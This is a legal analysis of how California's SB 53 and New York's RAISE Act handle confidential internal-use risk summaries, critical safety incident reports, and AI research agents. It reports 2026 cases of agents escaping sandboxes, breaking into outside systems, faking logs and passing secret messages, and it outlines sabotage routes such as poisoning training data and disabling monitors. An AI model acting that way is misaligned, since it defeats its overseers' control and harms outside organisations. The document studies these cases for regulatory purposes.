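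The states differ most in their rules on forwarding. California lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the provision does not mention internal-use summaries. That omission and the need-to-know rule suggest that Cal OES should not share the summaries outside the agency.

Suppose a summary shows that a company's agents have been probing the control systems of a regional power grid. No one has died, and the company says the agents did not deceive it, so it has not filed an incident report. Cal OES might want to warn federal officials, but on the stricter reading it can't send them the summary. It could argue that "personnel" with a specific need to know may include people outside Cal OES, since the Act does not limit the word to the agency's own staff. That argument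 is strongest for the Attorney General's office, which could hardly enforce the rules on summaries without seeing them. It is weaker for a federal agency, because the Act's forwarding clause lists the federal government as a recipient of other reports but not of these summaries.

New York's office may forward summaries to "other governmental entities" and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. In deciding, it may weigh the severity of an incident, continuing risks, the need to coordinate with other agencies, trade secrets and security. By contrast, California's officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security when they forward other reports. The phrase "governmental entities" has no geographic limit, so New York's office could apparently send a summary to a federal agency or to Cal OES. A developer that files in both states should assume that New York may share information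 even where California may not.

Both Acts exempt the summaries from public-records law. New York's clause has a drafting error, at least in the January print. It exempts reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The mistake probably came from copying California's law, which puts the duty in its transparency section, the equivalent of New York's section 1421. A journalist could argue that the exemption therefore does not cover the summaries. A court would probably reject this argument, because section 1421 requires no such report to the state, so the clause would have no effect if read literally. DIGIT could also try to rely on the general exemptions in the public-records law, such as the one for trade secrets.

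The exemptions may not cover every record related to a summary. California's exemption covers "a report of assessments", which does not obviously include a letter in which a company tells Cal OES that it will file once a year, or a list of the dates on which companies filed. Someone who requested these records might obtain them unless another exemption applied, and they would at least show whether a company was using the reporting system.

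California's yearly report, due from 1 January 2027, must give anonymised figures on critical safety incidents and need not mention the summaries. New York's report, due a year later, must also include any information that DIGIT considers relevant to frontier model safety. DIGIT could use this provision to describe in general terms what companies report about internal use, as long as it left out trade secrets and anything that would compromise security. Few companies exceed the thresholds, so readers could often guess which one a passage described even if the report did not name it.

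The duty to send summaries also still applies if the states accept federal rules in place of their own incident reporting. The section of California's Act that a developer can satisfy by following those federal rules mentions the summaries only to require Cal OES to receive and protect them.

### From public assessments to confidential summaries

SB 53 originally would have required much more public disclosure. According to Bennett's July 2025 analysis, each large developer would have had to publish on its website "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", rather than a summary. It could have redacted the assessment under much the same rules that now apply to frameworks. Its published safety protocol would also have had to state, in days, how often it would report these assessments, so anyone could have noticed a missed deadline.

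The July analysis argued that publication would help decision-makers, experts and the public understand and prepare for risks that arise before a model's release. Amendments proposed at that stage would also have required developers to publish assessments of dangerous capabilities.

The amendments of 5 September removed the requirement to publish and created the confidential summary. Bennett's September analysis repeats the warning about risks before release but drops the claim about informing experts and the public. The July analysis described the bill as giving "insight and scrutiny" to the whole process from training onwards, while the September analysis described it as giving "some insight and scrutiny".

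The legislative record explains the change only in general terms. Bennett lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and the California State Assembly's copy of the analysis has the same entry. Neither names the organisation that asked for it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the three groups behind the joint letter opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Any of them, or a company acting through them, could have made the request.

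The joint letter gives the best evidence of the likely reasons. Its signatories worried about trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and argued that letting companies redact documents protected these interests less well than not requiring disclosure. Even after the change, they warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get into Cal OES's files and that "without ironclad safeguards" the requirement could make people less safe. This concern is serious because a detailed assessment of how an agent might escape its controls would be useful to anyone trying to help one escape, and a state office holding such assessments from every leading developer would be an obvious target.

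But the letter also quotes the governor's working group, which wrote that "general details about risks of foundation models can be made public without undermining security" and advised care with specific vulnerabilities. The natural compromise under that advice would have been a general summary for the public and a detailed assessment for the state. The legislature instead made the general summary confidential and left the detailed assessment with the company.

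Confidentiality usually makes it easier to ask companies for more detail, because they no longer have to worry about who will read it. But the September amendments reduced both the number of people who would see the information and the amount of detail required. If the industry's consent depended on secrecy, the state could reasonably have asked for the full assessments in return.

The best argument for confidentiality is that a company has to report only the assessments it makes, so a requirement to publish them would have given it a reason to make fewer. Its lawyers might well have advised the safety team to put less in writing. A confidential summary carries less risk of embarrassment and so discourages assessments less, though some of the incentive remains because the documents could still be disclosed in a lawsuit.

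The July analysis also warned that decision-makers could overlook significant risks, because the bill at that point would have let only the Attorney General see incident reports. The committee proposed a yearly anonymised report, and the final Act includes one for incidents. The September text recreated the problem for internal-use summaries, which the July bill would have made public, by making them confidential without adding a yearly report on them. The Act gives lawmakers who later want to know whether the duty works no way to see the summaries or any digest of them. New York adopted the confidential version in 2026, but improved on it by letting its office share the summaries with other parts of government.

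### Filing since January 2026

California's duty has applied since 1 January 2026, so under the default schedule the first summaries were due around the end of March. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to a secure portal for submitting them. The portal also accepts reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public.

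The page quotes the statutory duty in full but adds no guidance, such as a template, an explanation of "internal use" or the date from which the three months run. It also does not list the companies that have filed or give the number of summaries received, so it does not confirm that any have arrived. Neither Act requires the offices to publish such figures. New York's public register will show who is subject to the duty but not who has sent a summary.

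The confidentiality rules bind the state offices, not the developers, so any developer may announce that it has filed a summary or publish its own. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest dividing the material. The part on misbehaving models would be suitable for a public version, and the part on insiders would go in a confidential annex, since describing the defences could help an insider get around them.

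The risk reports that Anthropic publishes voluntarily are the nearest public guide to what the summaries might contain. Maheshwari and colleagues drew on them for their template and cite two from 2026, a general risk report from February and a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. To the extent that these reports assess catastrophic risk from internal use, Anthropic must also send Cal OES a summary of them. That confidential summary would be a shorter version of documents that anyone can read on the company's website. The state would learn something new only from summaries of assessments that a company has not published.

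## When an incident inside the company must be reported

The confidential summaries cover dangers that a company has studied. Both Acts also require a developer to report separately to the state after a *critical safety incident*. This duty applies to every frontier developer, large or small, and covers models that no customer has ever used. However, Section 1427 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the Attorney General seek a penalty for a missed incident report only from a large frontier developer.

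Suppose a company's safety team concludes in April that the company's coding agents could switch off the software that monitors them and then cause a catastrophe. That conclusion is an assessment, and the company sends the state a summary of it on the quarterly schedule. If an agent switches off the monitoring in May and conceals it, the company may have to file an incident report within days. The team's later study of how much worse the May event could have been is a new assessment and belongs in the next summary.

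The incident report can be very short. AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) list the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The last item is close to a yes-or-no question. A company that interprets "internal use" narrowly could answer "no" after an agent escapes from a training run. The list does not include the model's name or whether the danger is continuing. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

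Members of the public can use the same channel, so the victim of an attack by another company's AI agent could file a report.

### Four kinds of incident

Both Acts define a critical safety incident in the same words, as any one of four events.

| Event | Harm required | Would count | Would not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission | Death or bodily injury | A thief uses a stolen model to disable a hospital's systems and a patient dies | A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt |
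| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Probably the full statutory threshold | An autonomous attack destroys $1.2 billion worth of records | The same attack destroys $900 million worth |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | An agent ignores an order to stop and injures a technician through laboratory equipment | An agent ignores an order to stop and erases a company's data |
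| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | An agent hides its escape from the developer's monitors in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | An agent openly ignores a restriction |

A developer must report stolen model weights or loss of control of a model if even one person is injured, and the injury need not be serious. Property damage alone never makes either one reportable. For example, if an agent escaped its controls and erased $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would not have to report the incident to the state.

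The injury requirement also delays reports of theft. If someone steals a model's weights in January and uses them to hurt people in June, the theft becomes reportable only in June. By then the developer may be unable to connect the injuries to its model, and the state has lost five months in which it could have looked for the thief.

The wording on catastrophic risk covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm above the threshold, so the phrase most naturally refers to harm of that size, which the state would already know about when the developer reported it. But a regulator could argue that a smaller harm counts if it came from a danger that could have killed hundreds.

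### The deadlines

Suppose a developer discovers at noon on 1 March 2027 that a critical safety incident has occurred and that people are still in danger.

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Police or another appropriate authority | Noon on 2 March (24 hours) |
| Report the incident in New York | DIGIT | Noon on 4 March (72 hours) |
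| Report the incident in California | Cal OES | 16 March (15 days) |

California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. The California State Assembly's analysis describes a deadline of 15 days from the incident itself, but the enacted text is clear, and the two dates can be months apart. New York's 72 hours start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Section 1422 does not specify which starting point prevails, but the earlier one should count, because the clause on reasonable belief would have no effect if a company could always wait for its own determination.

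The two starting points can produce very different deadlines. Suppose an alert comes in on 1 March, an engineer reads records on 5 March that show an agent hiding its actions from the company, and a safety committee concludes on 20 March that the event meets the legal definition. New York's deadline is arguably 8 March. In California, a regulator would argue that the deadline is 20 March, counting from when the engineer read the records. The company could argue that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only when the committee reached its conclusion, which would make the deadline 4 April. A company that operates in both states would struggle to make that argument, because its report to DIGIT would show that it already believed an incident had occurred.

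The 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, which need not be DIGIT or Cal OES. Because the main reporting duty is "subject to" this rule, a developer might argue that calling the police replaces the report to the state. The better reading is that the developer must do both, because the disclosure and the report go to different bodies for different purposes.

The emergency rule applies only if a critical safety incident has already occurred. If a thief copies a model's weights and threatens to use them against a hospital the next day, the theft is not yet a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt. Neither Act therefore requires the developer to warn anyone, though most companies would call the police anyway.

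### The incident that needs no injury

Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that a company must report before anyone is hurt, and only if it meets several conditions at once.

The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer. An agent that breaks a rule in plain view does not qualify, nor does one that deceives only a customer or the operator of an outside website. The Acts do not define deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the term is notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. The word "techniques" helps a regulator somewhat, because it directs attention to what the model did. For example, falsifying an activity log is a deceptive technique even if no one can establish what the model intended.

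The model must use deception *to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring*, so cheating on the quality of work is not enough. Arnold and Llerena cite a case from METR in which a model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version. The model deceived its evaluators but did not interfere with their controls. The controls must also belong to the developer, so an agent that defeats a customer's security system falls outside the definition. A failed attempt can qualify, since the text covers a model that uses deception "to subvert" controls and does not require success.

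*Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.* Without this exclusion, companies would have to report every test that succeeded in eliciting deception, which would give them a reason to test less. The exclusion is hard to apply when a model does more than its testers wanted. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a researcher at Anthropic challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model in April to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then also found a way to the wider internet. The exercise was meant to produce the escape but not the internet access. A developer would argue that both still happened in the "context" of the test, and that word supports the argument.

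The Acts do not give a baseline for judging whether an incident occurred "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." The phrase could mean that the incident itself made a catastrophe more likely, for instance because a copy of the model is now running on a server that the company does not control. It could also mean that the incident revealed a greater danger than anyone had thought. Under the second reading, a company that already expected its agents to behave this way could claim that the incident revealed nothing new. A repeat of an earlier incident would then, oddly, be harder to classify as reportable than the original.

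Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the law makes reporting depend on questions that reporting is meant to help answer. A company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the event points to a larger danger, until someone has investigated.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI systems got out of their developers' control in 2026, when only California's reporting duty was in force. New York's definition of an incident is identical, so the same analysis will apply there from January 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline. The developers have not published how much computing power they used to train these models, so the analysis below assumes that all of them are frontier models.

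| Incident | What the models reached | Reported harm | Was a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May and June | OpenAI's own research systems and the internet | Outage of an internal service | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents and a German website, May | The website | Agents hijacked the site | Not on the known facts |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face's servers, an OpenAI research cluster, accounts on other services | Loss of limited private data | Disputed |
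| OpenAI pre-release model, disclosed 20 July | The public site GitHub | None | Probably not |
| Three Anthropic incidents, from April | Real systems of three organisations | Unauthorised access | No |
| OpenAI agents and US government websites, disclosed in September | Sites of two federal agencies | None | Not on the known facts |

No public account mentions a report to Cal OES about any of them, but a company may have filed one, since incident reports are exempt from public-records law. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the Act, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

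In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and credentials, and gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) had reported in July that they also got into four accounts on four other services. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

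Nobody is known to have been injured, and OpenAI states that its customers' data and its products were unaffected, so only the rule on deception could have required a report. That rule excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion. KQED overstates the exclusion when it treats the matter as settled because the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

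They were less sure about deception, because in July no public account showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. More evidence came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its findings and METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published an independent report. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs.

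The reason an agent faked its logs matters in deciding whether the incident meets the definition, even though faked logs seem to fit it exactly. OpenAI says many agents believed the scoring program would check how they had found their answers. An agent that falsified its records to satisfy the scorer was cheating on a test, while one that did so to keep OpenAI's staff from noticing that it had left its environment was subverting the company's monitoring. The published accounts support the first motive more clearly than the second.

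The condition on catastrophic risk is also open to argument. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to satisfy, since the event caused limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties. OpenAI's first statement similarly stressed that the models were pursuing a narrow testing goal. But the agents had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human direction, two kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and treated it as evidence that such agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. After writing this, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the event showed no material increase in risk.

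California's officials nevertheless concluded that no report was due. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings, so he could not have taken the published evidence about the logs into account. In September a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not settle whether this incident was reportable. On the facts now public, the case for a report is stronger than Snow suggested, though OpenAI would still have a reasonable defence.

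If a report was due, its deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered the incident. A security alert on 19 July led the company to link its agents to the attack the next day, and it announced its involvement on 21 July. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August in California and by 23 July in New York, so OpenAI's voluntary disclosure came before either deadline. According to KQED, a spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

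OpenAI had seen signs earlier, however. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. Neither Act specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. New York's wording is stricter here because its reporting period can start when the developer learns the relevant facts, even if nobody has yet drawn the right conclusion from them. If the May events had been reportable and the team's knowledge had counted, even California's longer deadline would have passed by mid-June, several weeks before the attack.

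The May events happened while OpenAI was training new research models. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but the agents found ways to get both. By early July their activity had caused an outage of an internal service. The exclusion for evaluations does not apply to training, and the definition makes no exception for models still in development. It is again less clear that the events met the condition on catastrophic risk. The agents defeated a control by leaving notes for one another and reaching websites, but in May this had not obviously made a catastrophe more likely. A report was therefore probably not due, although these events led to the July attack.

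After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. All three operated on the mistaken assumption that they were still in a simulation.

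The rule on deception does not fit because a model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise and attacks it has not deceived its developer. The environments also belonged to or involved an outside partner, so some of the controls that failed may not have been Anthropic's. With no reported injury, Anthropic did not have to file an incident report. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

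Neither law's reporting rules require a developer to look for incidents, and the timing of Anthropic's search shows why this is a weakness. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest breach dated from April, but Anthropic identified the three breaches only on 23 and 24 July, after checking more than 141,000 test runs. If they had been reportable, California's deadline would have been 8 August, about three months or more after the first breach. A company that never searched would have had no deadline. The closest either law comes to requiring a search is that a large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies incidents.

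*The GitHub post.* On 20 July, a day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another pre-release model. KQED reports that this model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. No account describes any harm or any attempt by the model to conceal the post. The incident was therefore probably not reportable, since a model that posts in full view has broken through a control without using deception. If OpenAI assessed whether such escapes could lead to a catastrophe during internal use, the state would receive a summary of that assessment.

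In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company says it has notified affected organisations. Misusing a federal website, even through deception, would not meet the definition unless the agents also deceived OpenAI, and nothing OpenAI or CBS News describes indicates that they did.

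OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about their own failures, but journalists were the first to disclose the German case. Mission Local cites a Reuters report from early September that tied OpenAI to an incident about four months earlier, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

### Arguments over the threshold

Many people concluded from these events that the threshold is too high, including some who had opposed stricter laws. In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of the July breakouts had triggered the Act's disclosure rules. Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the Act strong but the work unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that his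 earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the companies met the thresholds for an incident report when the Act passed. Her remark suggests that legislators understood the duty as meant for a more dangerous future. Models became dangerous sooner than the definition allowed for, by breaking into real systems without hurting anyone, and the definition mostly excludes such break-ins.

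Arnold and Llerena propose that loss of control or deception should be enough to require a report, but that other events should require one too. Companies would also report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or exposed a failure of safety measures. They would report stolen weights and loss of control even if no harm followed. Arnold and Llerena argue that because the current reports contain so little, the law can require them for many more events and save its narrow categories for fuller disclosures. They would also give companies more time to report incidents that need no emergency response, so that staff could deal with the problem first.

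Cal OES would have learned little about the Hugging Face incident from the four items now on the form. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would want to know, such as how hard the environment was to escape, how the models' instructions may have encouraged them, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI's August account covers much of this, but no law required the company to publish it. Mission Local reports that OpenAI confined METR and Redwood to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

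Cal OES's worry about having to report every cybersecurity incident is a fair objection to a very low threshold. Agents in training constantly try things their developers did not intend, and an office would learn little from a report on each attempt. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices facing California, but also concludes that the state must make sure it receives enough information on serious cases.

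The 2026 figures suggest that a middle course would be manageable. If companies had been required to report whenever a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, Anthropic's 141,000 test runs would have produced three reports. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November under a law against unfair business practices, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. Even 80 four-item reports would not overwhelm a state office. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack, the German website incident and Anthropic's breaches without anyone having to decide whether a model was deceptive. It would have missed the May training runs, so it would need a second trigger for models that defeat the controls meant to contain them.

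The governor's office at first defended the existing law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. His expert panel recommended in November that companies report more kinds of incident, and do so within 48 hours, according to CalMatters. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to make these changes.

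## Whether the laws reach AI research agents

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. A *research agent* is an AI system that carries out steps of AI research or engineering for its developer with limited human direction, for example by writing training code, running an experiment and analysing the result. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work.

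Pistillo quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing internal goals for the same kind of work. He set a goal of an automated research intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) by September 2026, and a true automated researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter issue from July, put the effective computing power that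 OpenAI planned for the intern at about eight times the total of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

These measurements come from the companies themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work behind the 26 percent, and OpenAI tested its intern against its own definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites another Anthropic figure, a fourfold average gain in productivity among staff who used Mythos Preview. Maheshwari and colleagues advise care with staff surveys of this kind, because the answers depend on how the company words the questions, whom it asks, and whether it defines productivity as doing one task faster or doing more tasks at once.

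The effect on AI progress is also disputed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, compared the evidence in August 2026. Anthropic's own benchmarking found that its Mythos models were on a new, higher trend, while the research group Epoch AI found no recent speed-up.

Neither Act mentions research agents. The argument that the duty to send confidential summaries covers them runs as follows:

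1. The agent runs on a frontier model.
2. Its research work is internal use of that model.
3. The work carries a catastrophic risk as the Acts define it.
4. The developer has assessed that risk.
5. The developer therefore owes the state a summary of the assessment.

### The model behind the agent

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, such as the instructions it receives, the tools and passwords it can use, and a program that keeps running the model until the task is done. The Acts regulate models, but two provisions weigh against a company's arguing that an agent's dangers come from its software and therefore lie outside the law. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines an AI model as a "system that varies in its level of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, which fairly describes an agent. The exclusion for harm from a model combined with other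 software applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Companies often run agents in groups, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a frontier model" doing something harmful, and copies of a model should count as one model because the Acts identify a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and the copies share the same training. If 300 copies each carry out one innocent-looking step of a break-in, the Acts should therefore treat the whole break-in as the act of one model, even though no single copy has committed a cyberattack.

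Groups of different models are harder to classify. If a frontier model plans an experiment and hands the pieces to 200 agents that run on a small model, the frontier model directs the work and materially contributes to any harm that results. If the small models do the planning and call on the frontier model once to tidy up a script, it is difficult to attribute the harm to a frontier model. The Acts add up the computing power used across the stages of training one model, but not across models that work together. Fifty models each trained with 4×10^25 operations would therefore all fall below the threshold, however closely they cooperate.

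Small models are the most serious gap in the Acts' coverage of research agents. Companies have good reason to run agents on them because they are cheaper and faster, but a model distilled from a frontier model usually falls outside both Acts. A court has little room to broaden California's definition of a frontier model, because the State Assembly's analysis lists the exclusion of models below the computing threshold among the changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents.

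The framework can still cover some of this work. When small-model agents write the training code for the next frontier model, the company is using them to *develop* a frontier model, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers development. If the agents could plant a flaw that lets the new model escape its controls, the framework must address that risk for the new model. The risk falls outside the summary, which covers only internal use of the company's "frontier models". The public would therefore see the company's general approach to such flaws, but the state would receive no account of any particular study of them.

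### Research as internal use

Research agents do work that the company relies on, so their activity counts as internal use even on the narrow reading, which leaves out training and testing. This is true even when the agents are building a new model, because the company is using the existing model to develop the new one. A developer could argue that building a new model is development, whether people or agents write the code, but that argument confuses the model being developed with the model being used.

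Development and use overlap when a model works on its own training. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its research team used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. If an early version of a model monitors and debugs its own later training, that should count as internal use because the company depends on the debugging.

Charnock and colleagues avoid the problem by defining internally deployed models by their tasks. Their definition covers any model that a company uses for *privileged tasks*, meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or operating infrastructure. These include AI research, training data generation, model evaluation and safety research. Like the state Acts, and unlike the common academic definition, theirs includes models that are also sold to customers.

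The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit than the state Acts. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, it defines "use" to include use by the company that signs the code. It also identifies the capability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk that signatories must assess. A developer that signs the code must consider research automation as a danger in its own right, whereas the state Acts require a developer to consider it only if the research could lead to a kind of catastrophe they list.

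### How research work could lead to a catastrophe

According to IFP, automated research could increase danger by bringing forward risks that would otherwise arise later and by reducing human oversight. IFP names three outcomes: new offensive abilities for which defences are not ready, loss of control over models, and a concentration of power in the leading company. The state Acts treat these outcomes very differently.

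Loss of control fits best, because evading a developer's control is one of the listed kinds of conduct. Maheshwari and colleagues describe how an agent could do lasting damage from inside a research programme. It could poison the synthetic training data it helps to write, tamper with reinforcement learning tasks, or corrupt the code and AI graders the company uses to train and judge its next model. Such sabotage could compound from one model to the next, and staff might never find it.

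Each year, companies have a weaker defence if they claim that nobody could foresee an undetectable flaw. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and that Google and OpenAI also mention models that undermine human control or act against their developers' aims. Companies that publish plans for a danger have foreseen it, though they can still argue that the probability is too small to be material.

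Faster progress, the other way of increasing danger, fits the definition poorly because speed is not a kind of conduct. Suppose a company's human researchers would need 18 months to build a model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and public health agencies need 15 months to put better screening of DNA orders in place. If agents make the research 1.5 times faster, the model arrives after 12 months, three months before the screening instead of three months after it. The use of agents would arguably have contributed materially to any deaths in those three months.

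The company would answer that the danger comes from releasing the virus model and that it will assess that model then. Most regulators would probably accept this, since the statutory definition refers to an incident involving a particular model. The Acts therefore deal with acceleration one model at a time, after it has happened. Concentration of power falls outside the definition, including when executives misuse a model themselves.

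### Whether an assessment exists

Even if a research agent poses a catastrophic risk, the state learns of it only if the company has assessed that risk. Most of companies' current measurements of research automation are not assessments of catastrophic risk. For example, Anthropic's 26 percent figure measures who leads the work, and a score on RE-Bench, a public test of AI research skill, measures ability. A developer could track both every week without having to report anything to the state.

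The same figure can become part of an assessment if someone uses it to draw a conclusion about danger. A memo that reads "agents now write most of the code that trains the next model, and we judge sabotage unlikely because two engineers approve every change" is an assessment of risk from internal use, and the company must summarise it. A memo that uses the figure only to draw a conclusion about hiring plans is not such an assessment. Google's framework treats AI research as a risk category and OpenAI's covers self-improvement, so those two companies are more likely to write such assessments than a company that regards research agents as an ordinary tool.

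These assessments also go out of date quickly. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that arguments for safety based on a model's lack of ability are the most likely to erode, because models keep improving. A company might find in January that its agents are not skilled enough to hide a flaw in training code, give its engineers a stronger model in February, and send the state the January finding in April. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers send a full update within 14 days of a change that undermines their earlier argument. Neither Act contains such a rule.

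So the argument supports a narrower conclusion than its supporters might want. A developer owes the state a summary when its agents run on a model above the threshold and the developer has studied what those agents might do, but not merely because agents do a large part of the research.

### Circumventing oversight

The strongest textual basis for covering research agents is the framework item on internal use, because it refers to the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The item applies even without a customer, an injury or proof of deception.

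The phrase suits research agents because they work close to the mechanisms that oversee models. An agent with access to a company's code can often reach the monitoring software, the tests that decide whether a model is safe, and the records of who changed what. The text refers to "oversight mechanisms" in general, not only those that oversee the same model. On a plain reading, an agent that disables the monitoring of a different model or rewrites the tests for its successor has therefore circumvented an oversight mechanism.

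Because the Acts name circumvention as an example of catastrophic risk from internal use, a company can hardly deny that a study of whether its agents could get around their monitors is an assessment it must summarise.

The word "circumventing" does not cover a danger that may be more common. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that the pace of automated research could strain people's capacity to oversee it. If agents submit 4,000 code changes each week and ten reviewers can read 60 each, 3,400 changes, or 85 percent, are added unread. The company has let its oversight weaken without any agent circumventing it. To bring this within the framework, a regulator would have to rely on the broader language about catastrophic risk from internal use and show that the risk was material.

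### One quarter of automated research

The case below is set in the first quarter of 2027 and involves a large frontier developer that both Acts cover. Except where noted in the table, its agents run on an unreleased model above the computing threshold.

| Event | Framework | Confidential summary | Incident report | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write 80 percent of new code | Must cover the risk, but need not give the figure | Only if the company assessed the risk | No | General procedures only |
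| An agent removes a logging check | Must cover the risk, as circumvention of oversight | Only if the company assessed the risk | Only if the agent deceived the developer and the event shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Nothing about the event |
| An agent weakens a safety test | Must cover the risk, as circumvention of oversight | Only if the company assessed the risk | On the same conditions as the logging check | A false test result, if the company releases the new model |
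| Research runs 1.5 times faster | No clear duty | Only if an assessment links the speed to a catastrophe | No | Nothing |
| Some agents run on a model trained with 4×10^25 operations | Only where their work affects the development of a frontier model | No | No, though California encourages one | Nothing |

The framework will describe how the company reviews extensive internal use, but not what share of the company's code agents write. The state will learn that share only if the company chooses to include it in a summary.

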